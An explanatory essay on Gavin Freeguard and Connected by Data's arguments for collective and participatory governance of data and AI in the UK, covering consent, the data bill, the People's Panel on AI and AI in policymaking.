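# Gavin Freeguard's case for participatory and collective governance of data and AI

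## Who Gavin Freeguard is and what collective governance of data means

Gavin Freeguard is a British freelance researcher and policy adviser who works on how government collects, shares and uses data. Freeguard argues that the public, workers and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups and unions) should take part in decisions about data and AI, above all in the UK public sector. Freeguard has made much of this argument through Connected by Data, a small UK non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a powerful say in such decisions. Its *About us* page lists Freeguard as a freelance policy associate.

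Freeguard's background is political rather than technical. Freeguard studied history and politics, helped run the Orwell Prize for political writing, and advised the Labour politician Harriet Harman on culture, media and sport. From 2013 to 2020, Freeguard worked full time at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, ending as programme director. The job covered digital government and data, including Whitehall Monitor, a project that draws heavily on the data government publishes about itself. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that works on how data flows between organisations, appointed Freeguard as a special adviser in February 2021. According to the ODI's *Gavin Freeguard* page, the role expanded in November 2022 to include looking after its policy team until a new head arrived.

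The theory of collective data governance comes mostly from other people, and at Connected by Data chiefly from its founder, Jeni Tennison, who used to run the ODI. Freeguard's contribution is more practical and draws on knowledge of Whitehall. The Institute for Government's *Gavin Freeguard* page collects pieces on the lessons of the Post Office scandal, data in the justice system and data sharing during the pandemic, several of them summaries of roundtables with public servants. Freeguard also tracked data and AI policy in a newsletter, the Data Policy Digest. MyData's *Gavin Freeguard* page, from a 2023 conference, describes the associate's job as helping to coordinate civil society's work on the data protection bill then before Parliament. Freeguard has also worked on case studies of public bodies that did or did not involve the public, including work on panels in Camden and Liverpool.

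Tennison launched Connected by Data in March 2022, intending it to run for three to five years. In the founding statement, *Connected by data* (2022), Tennison wrote that collective approaches lacked a story as catchy as "you own your data", practical methods that organisations could use, and legal obligations to make them act on the results. In a March 2026 post explaining the planned closure in 2027 (Connected by Data, 2026), Tennison wrote that the original interest had been collective governance of data, but that ChatGPT's release about six months into the work shifted the conversation towards generative AI and its effects on workers. Emily Macaulay wrote in *Weeknotes* (2026) in August that the board would discuss in September whether the organisation should end or "regenerate" in some other form.

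### Notice, consent and where they run out

Data governance means deciding how data is collected, used, shared and deleted, and who makes those decisions. Data protection law leaves much of this to the individual by giving rights to the "data subject", the identifiable living person the data is about. Under notice and consent, an organisation tells that person what it wants to collect and why, and the person agrees or refuses. Later, the person can ask the organisation to show them the data, correct it or erase it.

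Tennison (2024), in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, recounts that the focus on individuals came out of medical and scientific research, and that in 1980 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, deliberately left groups out of its privacy guidelines so that its members could agree. Later laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), largely kept to those limits.

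Consent is also only one of the legal grounds for using personal data. Others include a contract, a legal obligation, an organisation's "legitimate interests" and, for public bodies, a "public task". A council can often use residents' data without asking them, so complaints about bad consent forms apply mainly to companies. In the public sector, where Freeguard works, residents often have no consent form to fill in, which if anything makes it more important to ask who decided to use their data.

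In *We need a more collective approach to data governance* (2022), Tennison gives three reasons why individual choice fails even where people have it. First, people choose badly because they lack time and knowledge, companies design the screens to steer them, and they can't negotiate the terms of services they depend on. Second, one person's choice affects others, since organisations now judge each of us by what similar people did. Tennison takes this point from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who calls data "relational". Finally, nobody can weigh the effects on markets, elections and the environment while setting up an email account.

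An invented example illustrates the second reason, which is the hardest to see. A council with 1,000 residents wants to predict who will fall behind on council tax. It lets people opt out of having their records used to build the model, and 100 do. The council builds the model from the other 900. Of those, 200 rent flats, and 60 of the 200 (30%) have been in arrears. Among the remaining 700, 35 (5%) have. The council then scores all 1,000 residents using only whether they rent a flat, which it already knows for other reasons. A flat renter who opted out scores 30%, the same as one who opted in.

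The problem can get worse. Suppose 40 of the 100 refusers rent flats and only two of those 40 ever fell behind. Their real rate is 5%, but the model's estimate is 30%. Their refusal also harms the other flat renters, because including the missing records would have lowered the estimate for everyone who rents a flat to about 26% (62 in 240).

Tennison says that people who refuse usually still have individual rights in such cases, because the score is about an identifiable person. But those rights do less than they seem to, since erasing a fact achieves little if the council can infer it again from data about their neighbours.

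In other cases, the individual right does not apply at all. Satellite navigation systems use aggregate traffic data to send drivers down side streets, and the people who live there get the noise, pollution and danger. The systems use no data about these residents, so they are not data subjects. Each resident's loss may also be too small to take to court, even though their combined loss is not. In its *Global Digital Compact Consultation* (2023), a submission to the United Nations, Connected by Data called people in this position "decision subjects" and asked regulators to protect them. The term covers the individuals or communities a decision affects, whether or not the data is theirs.

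Connected by Data commissioned the law firm AWO to examine how much of this gap existing law already fills in three British scenarios: police using old crime data to allocate patrols, a train company setting surge prices by algorithm, and a social media company taking down legitimate posts. Tennison's report found gaps in the law before a system goes live, after it does harm, and in what communities can learn about it. Tennison thought three changes could start immediately. Impact assessments should cover effects on communities and include consulting them; groups should be able to seek redress for harms too small for any one member to pursue; and organisations should disclose more about the systems they run.

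### Collective is one thing, participatory another

Collective data governance means making decisions about data for a group or for society as a whole, because the use of data affects more people than the person who consents to it. Participatory governance means giving the people affected by a decision a part in making it. Campaign material often presents the two together, and it is easy to treat an argument for collective governance as if it also supported participatory governance.

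Governance can be collective without being very participatory, as Tennison's favourite comparison, food safety, shows. We do not ask shoppers to test their food for poison. Regulators set limits for everybody, and people choose within them. But officials and scientists set most of those limits, with little help from the public. If data is like food, the comparison supports stronger regulation, but anyone who wants residents involved in decisions needs a further argument.

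Tennison makes a case for participation and distinguishes it from related terms. *Effective Data Governance* (2022) lists five qualities that governance should have: it should be collective, democratic (under the ultimate control of those it affects), participatory, deliberative (decided after weighing evidence and other views) and powerful (able to change what happens to the data). The case for participation rests on legitimacy, because people doubt decisions that organisations make about them in private, and on values, because who should gain and who should bear the risk is not a technical question. That seems right for the council's arrears model, where somebody has to decide whether a high score leads to a bailiff or an offer of help. The case is much weaker for a choice between encryption methods.

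How much people are involved varies widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI, looked at more than 100 cases. Its *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) sorts involvement into five levels, adapting Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which was written for American readers interested in planning.

| Degree | What the organisation undertakes to do | Example |
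|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tell people how it uses the data | Public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam |
| Consult | Hear people's views and tell them what difference they made | CityVerve, a project led by Manchester City Council |
| Involve | Work with people on the decision, but keep the final say | Public deliberation at the Danish Board of Technology, 1986–2011 |
| Collaborate | Negotiate, and adopt recommendations as far as possible | A global mental health data bank set up by the Wellcome Trust and Sage Bionetworks |
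| Empower | Give people most of the seats, or full control | Salus Coop, a Spanish data cooperative |

In *People and Participation*, Connected by Data describes participation as creating routes to "engage, consult and share power", which covers nearly everything in the table. For example, a council that says it has engaged residents may have published a web page or given up a veto.

The method used does not determine how much power participants have either. A deliberative panel is a small group of the public that learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. Organisers usually pick the members by lot, a procedure called sortition, and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and sex. Members hear from and question experts and people with a stake in the issue before deciding what they think should happen. An opinion poll records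 what people think without this preparation, and they may not have thought much about a subject as obscure as data linkage. Yet Ada places this kind of deliberation under both "involve" and "collaborate". Two identical panels could have quite different amounts of power, depending on what the organiser promised to do with their recommendations.

Tennison admits that many such exercises have ended in conclusions that the data holders never adopted, and that advisory boards have objected to uses of data and lost. Tennison would therefore require data holders to publish how the decision was made, let outsiders scrutinise it, and provide routes of appeal and redress. Panels are also expensive, and Tennison accepts that their scale should match the importance of the decision.

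### Who speaks for the community?

Tommaso Fia and Gijs van Maanen, academics who study data governance, complain in *Through thick and thin* (2025) that writers on collective governance keep invoking "community" but rarely say what they mean by it. They find the word used for people who suffer the same data harm, individuals who band together to manage data, city dwellers in general, and whole political cultures in the Global South. These groups want different things and have different amounts at stake. The complaint also applies to Connected by Data, whose mission is to "put community at the centre", though Fia and van Maanen mention it only in a footnote, as an organisation doing similar work to the frameworks they discuss.

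For the invented council, the community might be the 100 who refused, the 240 who rent flats, or all 1,000, who together lose money when people do not pay. Connected by Data usually answers "those affected", which covers all three groups, but someone still has to decide how much each should count.

Connected by Data has done some of the missing work in MyData's *In this together*, a 2023 paper it wrote with three other organisations. The paper separates "express" groups, which people choose to join, from "automatic" groups, which other people sort them into. A union is an express group with members, officers and elections, so it is clear who speaks for it and how to remove them. The flat renters are an automatic group, and may not know they are a group until the scores arrive. The paper also acknowledges that representatives create problems of their own, since they know more than the people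 they act for, their interests may diverge from those people's, and somebody has to pay them.

Sortition avoids part of this problem, because panel members resemble the public and do not claim a mandate from it. But a panel that matches the public's proportions may include nobody from a very small group. A panel of 20 drawn from the 1,000 residents would include about five flat renters. If only 20 residents had some disability that the model handled badly, the panel would on average contain fewer than one of them. Tennison regards hearing marginalised people as among the most important parts of participation, and to do that an organiser has to recruit them specifically, which means deciding beforehand who they are.

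There is a firmer reply to another worry, that the group will override the individual. Tennison says that people still make personal choices under collective governance, which sets the limits of those choices and how organisations present them. *In this together* calls individual rights "necessary but not sufficient" and points out that groups rely on them, as when one person's request to see their own file exposes a practice that harms hundreds. Ada also presents participation as a complement to legal rights. This is persuasive in most cases, though Tennison also notes the legal scholar Asaf Lubin's concern that collective rights could weaken individual ones or entrench unjust groups.

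The difficult case is when a residents' panel approves the arrears model and the same 100 people still object. On Tennison's account, the panel could allow the model but insist on a right to refuse the score as well as the use of one's records, which would leave the objectors better off than before. But somebody has to convene the panel and frame its question, and in the public sector that will often be the council that wants the model.

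## 2023 to mid-2024: who was heard on the data bill and at the AI summit

In 2023 the British government was rewriting data protection law and preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety. Connected by Data complained that ministers were listening mainly to industry on both. Freeguard spent much of that year documenting who was heard and helping other organisations ask to be heard.

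### The data bill

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have loosened the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after Brexit. According to the first edition of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, ministers introduced the bill in July 2022, postponed its first debate when Liz Truss replaced Boris Johnson, and brought back much the same text under Rishi Sunak in March 2023.

The bill's important change for AI concerned decisions that software makes without a person. In written evidence to MPs in November 2022, Connected by Data said that the law allowed such decisions only in situations proven safe, and that the bill would allow them everywhere except in situations judged risky. That simplifies the law, which allowed them on grounds such as consent or a contract rather than proof of safety, but it is right that the bill would have loosened the restrictions. A council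 that wanted software to decide which residents to chase for arrears would have been allowed to do so by default, instead of being forbidden by default.

Much of the rest of the bill was uncontroversial, such as digital identity checks and a national map of underground pipes and cables. A few days before MPs voted in November 2023, more than 150 pages of amendments appeared, most of them from the government. They included a power for the Department for Work and Pensions to look into benefit claimants' bank accounts. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, later led more than 40 organisations in demanding that ministers drop it.

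Ministers promised "simpler, easier, clearer regulation" that would help businesses innovate. Connected by Data replied, in the briefings on its page *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, that the savings were small. Most small firms were already exempt from the most expensive GDPR duties, and the largest firms would still have to follow other countries' rules. The bill also put at risk the EU's decision that British law protects personal data well enough for it to flow freely between the EU and the UK. Connected by Data wanted amendments to address harm to groups, give people better ways to challenge automated decisions and involve the public in decisions about data.

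Parliament heard this case in May 2023, when Tennison gave evidence to the committee of MPs examining the bill, on the same day as the data protection regulator and business groups. The complaint was about who had shaped the bill before it reached that stage, and the best evidence for it came from the government. Its notes to the King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the coming year's laws, described the bill as "co-designed with industry, for industry". In the ninth edition of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), Freeguard wrote that the notes "say the quiet part out loud" and showed "little thought for the impact on the public". The government's phrase confirms that industry helped to design the bill, but not that the public, whom nobody had asked, would have designed a better one.

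### Freeguard's network and newsletter

Connected by Data brought together the Data and AI Civil Society Network so that charities, unions and campaign groups could share briefings on the bill and coordinate their lobbying. Freeguard chaired an open call where anyone interested could give a first reaction to the bill in confidence and look for allies.

The Data Policy Digest, which began in April 2023, supplied the network up to twice a month with news of bills, ministerial appointments, committee hearings and other groups' reports. It was most useful to organisations that couldn't pay someone to follow Parliament full time. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, which funds political campaigning, paid for both the Digest and the network, so much of civil society's shared knowledge of data policy depended on one grant. After the trust turned down the next application, Freeguard announced in the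 28th edition, in January 2025, that the newsletter would stop in that form. A shorter 29th edition followed while the search for money continued.

Connected by Data's archive credits Freeguard with compiling the *Data Policy Digest*, but it is less clear who wrote the earliest editions. The first four are unsigned and give a colleague called Jonathan as the contact; Freeguard's address appears from the fifth. In the third edition, the writer mentions speaking at the MyData conference in Helsinki, which suggests it was Freeguard, who has a speaker's page for the conference.

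That third *Data Policy Digest*, from June 2023, covers Downing Street's AI roundtables with industry and calls civil society and the public "notably absent". By October the government was choosing guests for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. "Most of us are on Santa Sunak's naughty list", Freeguard wrote in the eighth *Data Policy Digest* (2023), adding that the response to a freedom of information request had been delayed. Alongside the jokes, the digests give a fairly exact record of who attended, the kind of evidence Freeguard had used at the Institute for Government to examine Whitehall. Attendance is weaker evidence of influence, though, since a minister can invite a charity and ignore its views.

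### What Connected by Data wanted instead

In November 2022, Connected by Data submitted evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into AI governance. The evidence names no author, and the organisation had three staff at the time. It demanded that regulation recognise the effects of AI on groups and society as well as on individuals. It also demanded that the people and communities affected have a right to participate in developing and governing AI systems, and that they be able to hold organisations to account through transparency, penalties, redress and complaints that others can bring on their behalf.

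To make organisations accountable, Connected by Data wanted them to publish figures on the overall effects of their systems, and wanted civil society groups to be able to complain without first finding a victim to authorise them. It argued that someone who gets an insurance quote cannot tell whether the insurer charges people of another race less, because the bias shows only when somebody compares thousands of quotes. Individual complaints will therefore miss it, for much the same reason that individual consent fails to protect groups. Article 80(2) of the GDPR lets countries allow complaints without a victim's authorisation, but the UK had chosen not to.

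The right to participate was vaguer. Connected by Data called for it in strong terms, but most of the detail concerned consultation. For example, regulators would consult the public on general rules for AI in recruitment, and each employer would consult staff and likely applicants about its own system. On the Ada Lovelace Institute's scale, consulting is one step above informing. An employer could consult people, explain its decision and still buy software they had objected to.

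In September 2023, Connected by Data tried to turn such ideas into commitments that governments could sign. Freeguard and two colleagues, Tim Davies and Helena Hollis, attended the Tallinn summit of the Open Government Partnership, through which governments and civil society agree plans for greater openness. Freeguard reported in the sixth *Data Policy Digest* (2023) that they had run a workshop there. Hollis (2023), in *Connected Conversation*, described three draft commitments that came out of it. One would create oversight groups with the power to advise on, question and publicly report on the data and AI systems that public bodies buy. Another would have national and local governments develop their data and AI strategies through public deliberation.

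The procurement draft is more concrete than the earlier right to participate because it specifies when people could act and what power they would have, although they could only cause embarrassment and could not block a procurement. Progress was also slow. Two years later, Connected by Data's *Participatory Governance of AI* (2025), which reported on the partnership's summit, listed public involvement in procurement among "potential approaches".

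The pamphlet *A progressive vision for data and AI policy*, aimed at a future Labour government, followed in October 2023. Connected by Data and the Fabian Society, a left-wing think tank, launched it at the Labour Party conference, with Labour's shadow AI minister on the panel. Freeguard promoted it as "our" vision, with contributions from across civil society, so it is a collective work. Connected by Data developed it with Labour Together, a think tank close to the party leadership, first convening a small group of experts and then opening the discussion to other organisations. This process was wider than a Downing Street roundtable, but most participants were still professionals.

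### The People's Panel on AI

The summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, focused on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, organised an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They told Sunak that the summit was a "missed opportunity" dominated by big technology companies. Adam Cantwell-Corn, Connected by Data's campaigns officer, asked in its press release on the letter (2023) for a range of communities and experts to have "an equal seat at the table".

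Freeguard and Tennison ran a session that week on writing an alternative agenda for the summit. The more ambitious response was the People's Panel on AI, which followed the AI Fringe, a week of public events in London held alongside the summit. Davies and other colleagues mostly ran the panel, though Freeguard publicised it.

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects people by lottery, picked the members. Tennison and Davies explain in *Let's give people power over AI* that the foundation matched them to the population on age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, deprivation, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The organisers had planned for 12 members but ended up with 11, including retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

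Over four days the members tried out AI tools, questioned specialists and went to Fringe sessions on subjects such as work and democracy. They watched the summit itself on a livestream. On the Friday they presented seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, set out in full:

- a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the Global South;
- a British system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making";
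- efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes and workplaces;
- training for people whose work AI changes, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into;
- a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept on;
- a shared vision of AI that serves human needs;
- transparency, for example through a "black box" record that investigators could open when a system goes wrong.

The training fund and the black box are specific enough for a government to accept or reject. Most of the other points on the list are aims that few people at the Fringe would have opposed. Antony Walker of techUK, the technology industry's trade body, praised the list and said some of its points were already part of the debate. He thought the crucial point was the need to involve people.

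Several recommendations make that point, but it should be treated with some caution. The organisers campaign for public participation, and they had asked the members to imagine how people might take part in future decisions about AI. Members who had been given that task and enjoyed the experience were likely to recommend more participation. Their complaints about the week are more informative because they were less predictable. The members wanted to hear more about climate change, the harm social media already does and the power of technologists, but also about practical protection against AI as a weapon of mass destruction. So they did not simply side with civil society against the summit's interest in extreme risks.

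The organisers acknowledged in the AI Fringe report that 11 people could not represent everyone. A panel that small is even more likely than one of 20 to miss a minority altogether.

Two of the panel's members opened techUK's ethics conference in December, others joined discussions about AI in schools, and the group kept meeting monthly on Zoom. But in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), the organisers promised support only until the end of March and appealed for sponsors. The government had not commissioned the panel and had no obligation to respond to it. Years later, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reported a call for a standing, properly funded assembly. It cited a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

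### Is deliberation too slow for AI?

Connected by Data hoped the panel would disprove the criticism that public deliberation takes months to organise, by which time the technology has changed. According to the organisation's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), the project came together in six weeks, and the members could offer informed views after about six hours of discussion. Henrietta Hopkins, whose firm ran the sessions, had worried that the timetable was too short for proper deliberation. At an event that Connected by Data (2024) wrote up the following March, she said that the team had kept to its principles and that the intensity had helped the members trust each other.

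These are the organisers' own judgements, but the dates are certain. Organisers can assemble a group of strangers in six weeks, and the group can learn enough about AI to produce recommendations within a week. Government consultations often take longer. The one on the AI white paper that year ran from the end of March to late June.

Keeping up with AI is harder once a panel has ended. Tennison and Davies recall that members learned from seeing that ChatGPT couldn't answer questions about that day's weather, and that seeing such limits made them more hopeful about AI. Chatbots now routinely look up the weather. A panel that is reassured by a system's limits may need to meet again when those limits disappear, which is a good reason for the members' request to continue. A one-off panel therefore works better for questions about values, such as who should pay for retraining, than for questions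 about what a particular model can do.

The participation arranged in those six weeks was also fairly weak. Connected by Data accepted that reviews of this kind may not make members of the public "decision makers" and may only let them influence policymakers. A panel with binding power over, for instance, the release of a model would need legal authority and an agreed question, and the experiment did not test how long those take to arrange.

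### Hearing people who say the computer is wrong

In January 2024 a television drama brought national attention to the Post Office scandal. For years the Post Office had prosecuted the people who ran its branches over shortfalls caused by its faulty accounting software, Horizon. Almost 1,000 people were convicted in cases linked to Horizon.

The Institute for Government's *Six lessons government should learn from the Post Office scandal* appeared that month. The institute lists it among Freeguard's work, but the article credits several unnamed "IfG experts" and does not say who wrote which lesson. It advises officials to look for patterns in complaints, keep an open mind about their credibility, and ask junior colleagues who are closer to the facts. It warns against "blind faith in automated systems", criticises the courts' presumption that computers work properly, and objects that the data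 bill would relax protections just as government was becoming keener on AI.

None of this amounts to a call for public participation. The branch managers had spoken up for years, and the people with power had not believed them. A residents' panel set up when Horizon was introduced might never have found the faults. The managers needed access to evidence, a court that did not assume the software was right, and officials with a duty to investigate. That supports Connected by Data's demand for accountability much more directly than its demand for a right to participate. Tennison and Davies draw slightly broader lessons, that ordinary people need to be "heard and trusted" when software fails and that collective action works.

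The scandal does lend some support to the Tallinn draft on procurement. The institute notes that government struggles to leave a failing IT contract, because services stop when the system does. If outsiders are to have any influence over such a system, they need it before government signs the contract.

### How the bill fell

The data bill reached the House of Lords in December 2023, where "several Lords were a-leaping with anger", according to the eleventh edition of Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2024). Peers were still working through it when Sunak called a general election for July 2024, and the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved.

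Labour won the election and announced a replacement bill within two weeks. The new bill kept many of the less controversial parts, including the underground map and digital identity checks, and became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In the 22nd *Data Policy Digest*, Freeguard welcomed the loss of some of the old bill's worst parts and hoped the new government would "listen to voices beyond a small slice of industry".

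The campaign may have contributed to that, but Labour had attacked the bill in the Commons from the start and had its own reasons to drop parts of it. The party had already wavered on public participation. In the 14th *Data Policy Digest* in March 2024, Freeguard noted that Keir Starmer's chief of staff, Sue Gray, had expressed support for citizens' juries, and that the Telegraph soon reported a retreat.

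## July 2024 to 2025: the argument against letting technology lead policymaking

Labour came to power in July 2024 with high hopes for AI. The new government moved its digital teams into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to draw up a plan for using AI across the country. In the same months, Freeguard argued in *Definitions, digital, and distance* that officials should not start from the technology.

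The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity separate from the trust that funded the Data Policy Digest, published the essay as one of seven answers to the question of how far AI can improve policymaking. The essay is undated, but it appeared between the UK election of July 2024 and the US election that November, because Freeguard mentions a reorganisation that followed the first and Public Digital's *PD Newsletter #89* linked to the essay before the second.

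### What is wrong with policymaking?

Freeguard starts by looking for the government's definition of "policy" and has trouble finding one. The best candidate is "statements of the government's position, intent or action", from a 2012 blog post by the Government Digital Service, the team that moved public services online. The search is partly a joke, but Freeguard also wants to settle what policymaking is, and what is wrong with it, before asking whether AI can help.

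The essay then lists common complaints. Officials rely on the evidence and outside groups that are easiest to reach. The people who write a policy work apart from the people who deliver it. Departments struggle to share data, ministers change jobs and bring new priorities, and politicians sometimes choose a policy and then look for evidence.

Freeguard does not separate the faults AI might help with from those it won't, but doing so shows why the order of the questions matters. AI might well find evidence in more places, or find that another department tried the same thing years ago. But it won't keep ministers in post for longer, and ministers who have already made a decision will only get evidence to support it sooner.

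For each way AI might help policymaking, Freeguard gives a way it might make things worse. The last column of this table adds how much improvements in models have reduced the harm since 2024.

| AI could | It could also | Have better models helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Use more data, faster | Favour what is easy to measure, strip out context and repeat old biases | Only partly, since a model can't restore facts that nobody recorded |
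| Record how officials reached a decision | Hide the reasons inside a system that outsiders can't inspect | Little, since openness is mostly the government's choice |
| Summarise submissions and suggest ideas | Produce gibberish | Mostly |
| Lead to better policy | Cover up faults in the organisation, which then go unfixed | No, and better tools may make this more tempting |

Freeguard's worry about gibberish is partly out of date. The New Statesman (2026) reported in April that text written by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had entered an act of Parliament. Officials also use such models to draft emails and summarise ministers' briefings. But Freeguard linked the gibberish to the government's poor records, and that concern still applies. A current model working from incomplete files will probably write a fluent summary with gaps, which an official is less likely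 to notice than nonsense.

Freeguard's pairs are weakened by the lack of any estimate of which outcome is more likely. They are also not specific to AI, since a similar list could have been written about spreadsheets. The list cannot settle whether a department should use a particular tool, which Freeguard accepts by welcoming pilots. Other contributors to the series took firmer positions. Pérez-Ortiz, in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, thought that AI could be a significant asset to policymakers, while MacQuillan, in *Public policymaking*, thought it could not address the structural problems that prevent change.

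### Putting a form online, or getting rid of it

Freeguard's second argument draws on the digital reforms of the 2010s. At first, departments digitised existing processes, for example by putting a paper form on a website, but more ambitious reformers redesigned the whole service. Drivers no longer needed a paper disc to prove they had paid vehicle tax, because cameras could check number plates against a register. Government could similarly link its data to work out who is entitled to a benefit and pay it without waiting for a claim.

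Officials can add AI to each stage of the present policymaking process, or they can ask whether it makes a different process possible. Freeguard prefers the second approach but admits that small improvements matter, since a shorter form helps people claiming benefits. He also warns that many AI systems repeat past patterns because they depend on existing data and assumptions.

Redesign needs more scrutiny than digitisation because its mistakes can be harder for the people affected to notice, though Freeguard doesn't spell this out. A claimant can see a bad form and complain about it, but someone wrongly left out of an automatic payment by linked databases may never learn that there was a decision to challenge.

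### Thirty thousand responses

Many of the faults Freeguard describes in policymaking involve distance between departments, between policy and delivery, or between officials and the effects of what they do. He writes that "perhaps the key distance" is between the state and the public. His main example is the public consultation, in which a department publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment.

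Freeguard quotes an estimate from the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for officials, that a consultation with 30,000 responses takes about 25 analysts three months to analyse and write up. Each analyst therefore has to get through 1,200 responses, or about 20 every working day, while also helping to write the report, and can't read them very thoughtfully at that rate.

The Incubator built a tool that finds patterns in the responses for officials to interpret. If five analysts could use it to do the job in the same three months, the department would save 60 months of work. Freeguard calls the possible saving a "big win".

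In May 2025 the government announced the first live test of the tool, which it calls Consult. The Scottish Government had asked the public about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures and received more than 2,000 responses. Consult proposed themes, officials checked and refined them, and the software then sorted the responses. The results were nearly identical to those of officials who did the work by hand, which gives the government a good reason to use the software.

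Freeguard also worries that once people know software reads their responses, they may write for the software, as companies write web pages to rank higher in search results. Suppose a campaign group asks a chatbot for 3,000 letters that make the same point in different words. In a consultation with 30,000 responses, that point would appear in at least 10% of them. Officials can easily spot identical letters, but these would seem to come from 3,000 different people. Better models make this problem worse, because campaigners can use them too.

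How much it matters depends on what a consultation is for. If officials read responses for reasons and facts, the 3,000 letters add nothing to the first one. But a chart of how often each theme came up looks much like an opinion poll, and a busy minister may read it as one. It would be a bad poll even without cheating, because the respondents chose themselves.

Freeguard asks whether AI would merely speed up a process that needs rethinking. A 2016 report for the Government Digital Service had already suggested methods that draw out deeper views than a survey does. Pol.is, a tool that Taiwan has used alongside in-person meetings, lets participants vote on each other's short statements. It uses machine learning to group people who vote alike and identify statements that different groups support. Freeguard also recommends methods that need no software, and mentions Camden's residents' panels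 and the People's Panel on AI.

The essay's conclusion is weaker than these examples. Freeguard writes that policymaking should make people's lives better, "which is why we should listen to them". That follows only if people know things officials don't or have a right to take part in the decision. The passage on distance supports the first premise. The second would require more than listening, which is close to "consult", the second-lowest of the Ada Lovelace Institute's five levels. The Consult tool makes it cheaper to listen to 30,000 people but doesn't give any of them more influence.

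### More than a frontier AI bill

Connected by Data put a similar case to MPs in *Technology in Public Services* (2024), an unsigned briefing for a Commons debate on 2 September. The organisation contrasted Keir Starmer's promise to harness "the full potential of AI" with the fax machines still in parts of the NHS. It also asked whether government should avoid algorithmic decisions about vulnerable people altogether, citing scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan in which automated systems accused benefit claimants of fraud.

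Connected by Data left that as a question in the briefing, but was firmer about openness. It wanted government to share its assessment of a system's likely effects before the system goes live, and measurements of the actual effects afterwards. It wanted civil society groups to have legal rights and money so that they could detect harm early. It also told government to "partner" with public servants and their unions, the public and civil society, but did not say who should decide when the partners disagree.

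Its best practical argument drew on an earlier plan to collect patients' records from GPs, after which 1.5 million people opted out of sharing their data. Distrust on that scale leaves the data incomplete, so even a minister who cares only about efficiency has a reason to ask people first.

Meanwhile, Freeguard was still recording who had access to policymaking. In the 24th Data Policy Digest, published on the day of the debate, Connected by Data reported signs on social media that DSIT was consulting some outsiders about Clifford's plan but not parts of civil society. The same edition gave an email address for anyone with ideas, so these groups could still contribute, but on their own initiative. Freeguard hoped that Clifford would attend a meeting of the civil society network.

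The government had also promised a law on AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) welcomed its July commitment to binding rules for the most powerful models and urged ministers to introduce a bill soon. By late October, according to the 26th Data Policy Digest from Connected by Data, ministers were expected to propose a narrow bill on frontier AI. It would make companies' voluntary safety agreements compulsory and give the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, a legal footing.

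On 31 October, Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the think tank Demos held a workshop on what the country needed beyond that bill. Rules for the companies that build the biggest models would not cover a council's arrears model, a benefits department's fraud checks or accounting software like Horizon. Even the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from a think tank that strongly favours AI, acknowledged that many regulators lacked the money, powers and expertise to deal with problems such as bias. However, a narrow bill should be easier to pass, and trying to address every other problem in it could have delayed it.

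The narrow bill stalled anyway. On the workshop's anniversary, Freeguard (2025) posted on social media, "we're still waiting for an AI Bill". According to the Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025), the bill was by then expected in the King's Speech of 2026, partly because ministers hesitated to diverge from the Trump administration. In March 2026, Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call* reported complaints at a Westminster event about a "wait and see" approach. The event's host, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes, wants one law covering every sector. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, he noted that the government accepted the need for legislation on frontier AI, copyright and chatbots but planned no general AI law.

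The position has been less clear since then. Naughton wrote in *The six principles of AI* (July 2026) that Andy Burnham, then expected to become prime minister, had kept any thoughts on AI private. A new prime minister can drop the bill or move responsibility for it. Under Starmer, DSIT was drafting the bill while its Incubator built AI tools for the rest of government, so the department that would regulate AI was also promoting it.

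### The case for moving fast

Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations, including one to "drive AI adoption across the whole country". Starmer accepted all of them. The UK Government's AI Playbook, a guide for officials, presents the plan as a route to growth and to benefits for people across the country. Ibison pointed out in *An update on AI at JRF* that the plan did not mention civil society.

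There is a serious argument for working this way, because delay also harms people, such as patients on waiting lists and claimants whose letters nobody has opened. The senior judge Geoffrey Vos told the Manchester Law Society in March 2024 that "we owe a duty to those we serve" to use technology that makes a service better, quicker and cheaper. Civil Service World's *Why the policy profession must embrace AI* applies his remark to civil servants. Another argument is competition between countries. The minister Pat McFadden, quoted in Campaign Strategy's *Conclusions From AI's 'War on Truth'*, said that those who opt out will "see it developed elsewhere".

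Expert advice is also compatible with democracy. Labour had just won an election, Clifford could only make recommendations, and ministers answer to Parliament for the ones they accept. A panel of residents is poorly suited to judge much of what such a plan has to cover, such as how much computing power the country needs.

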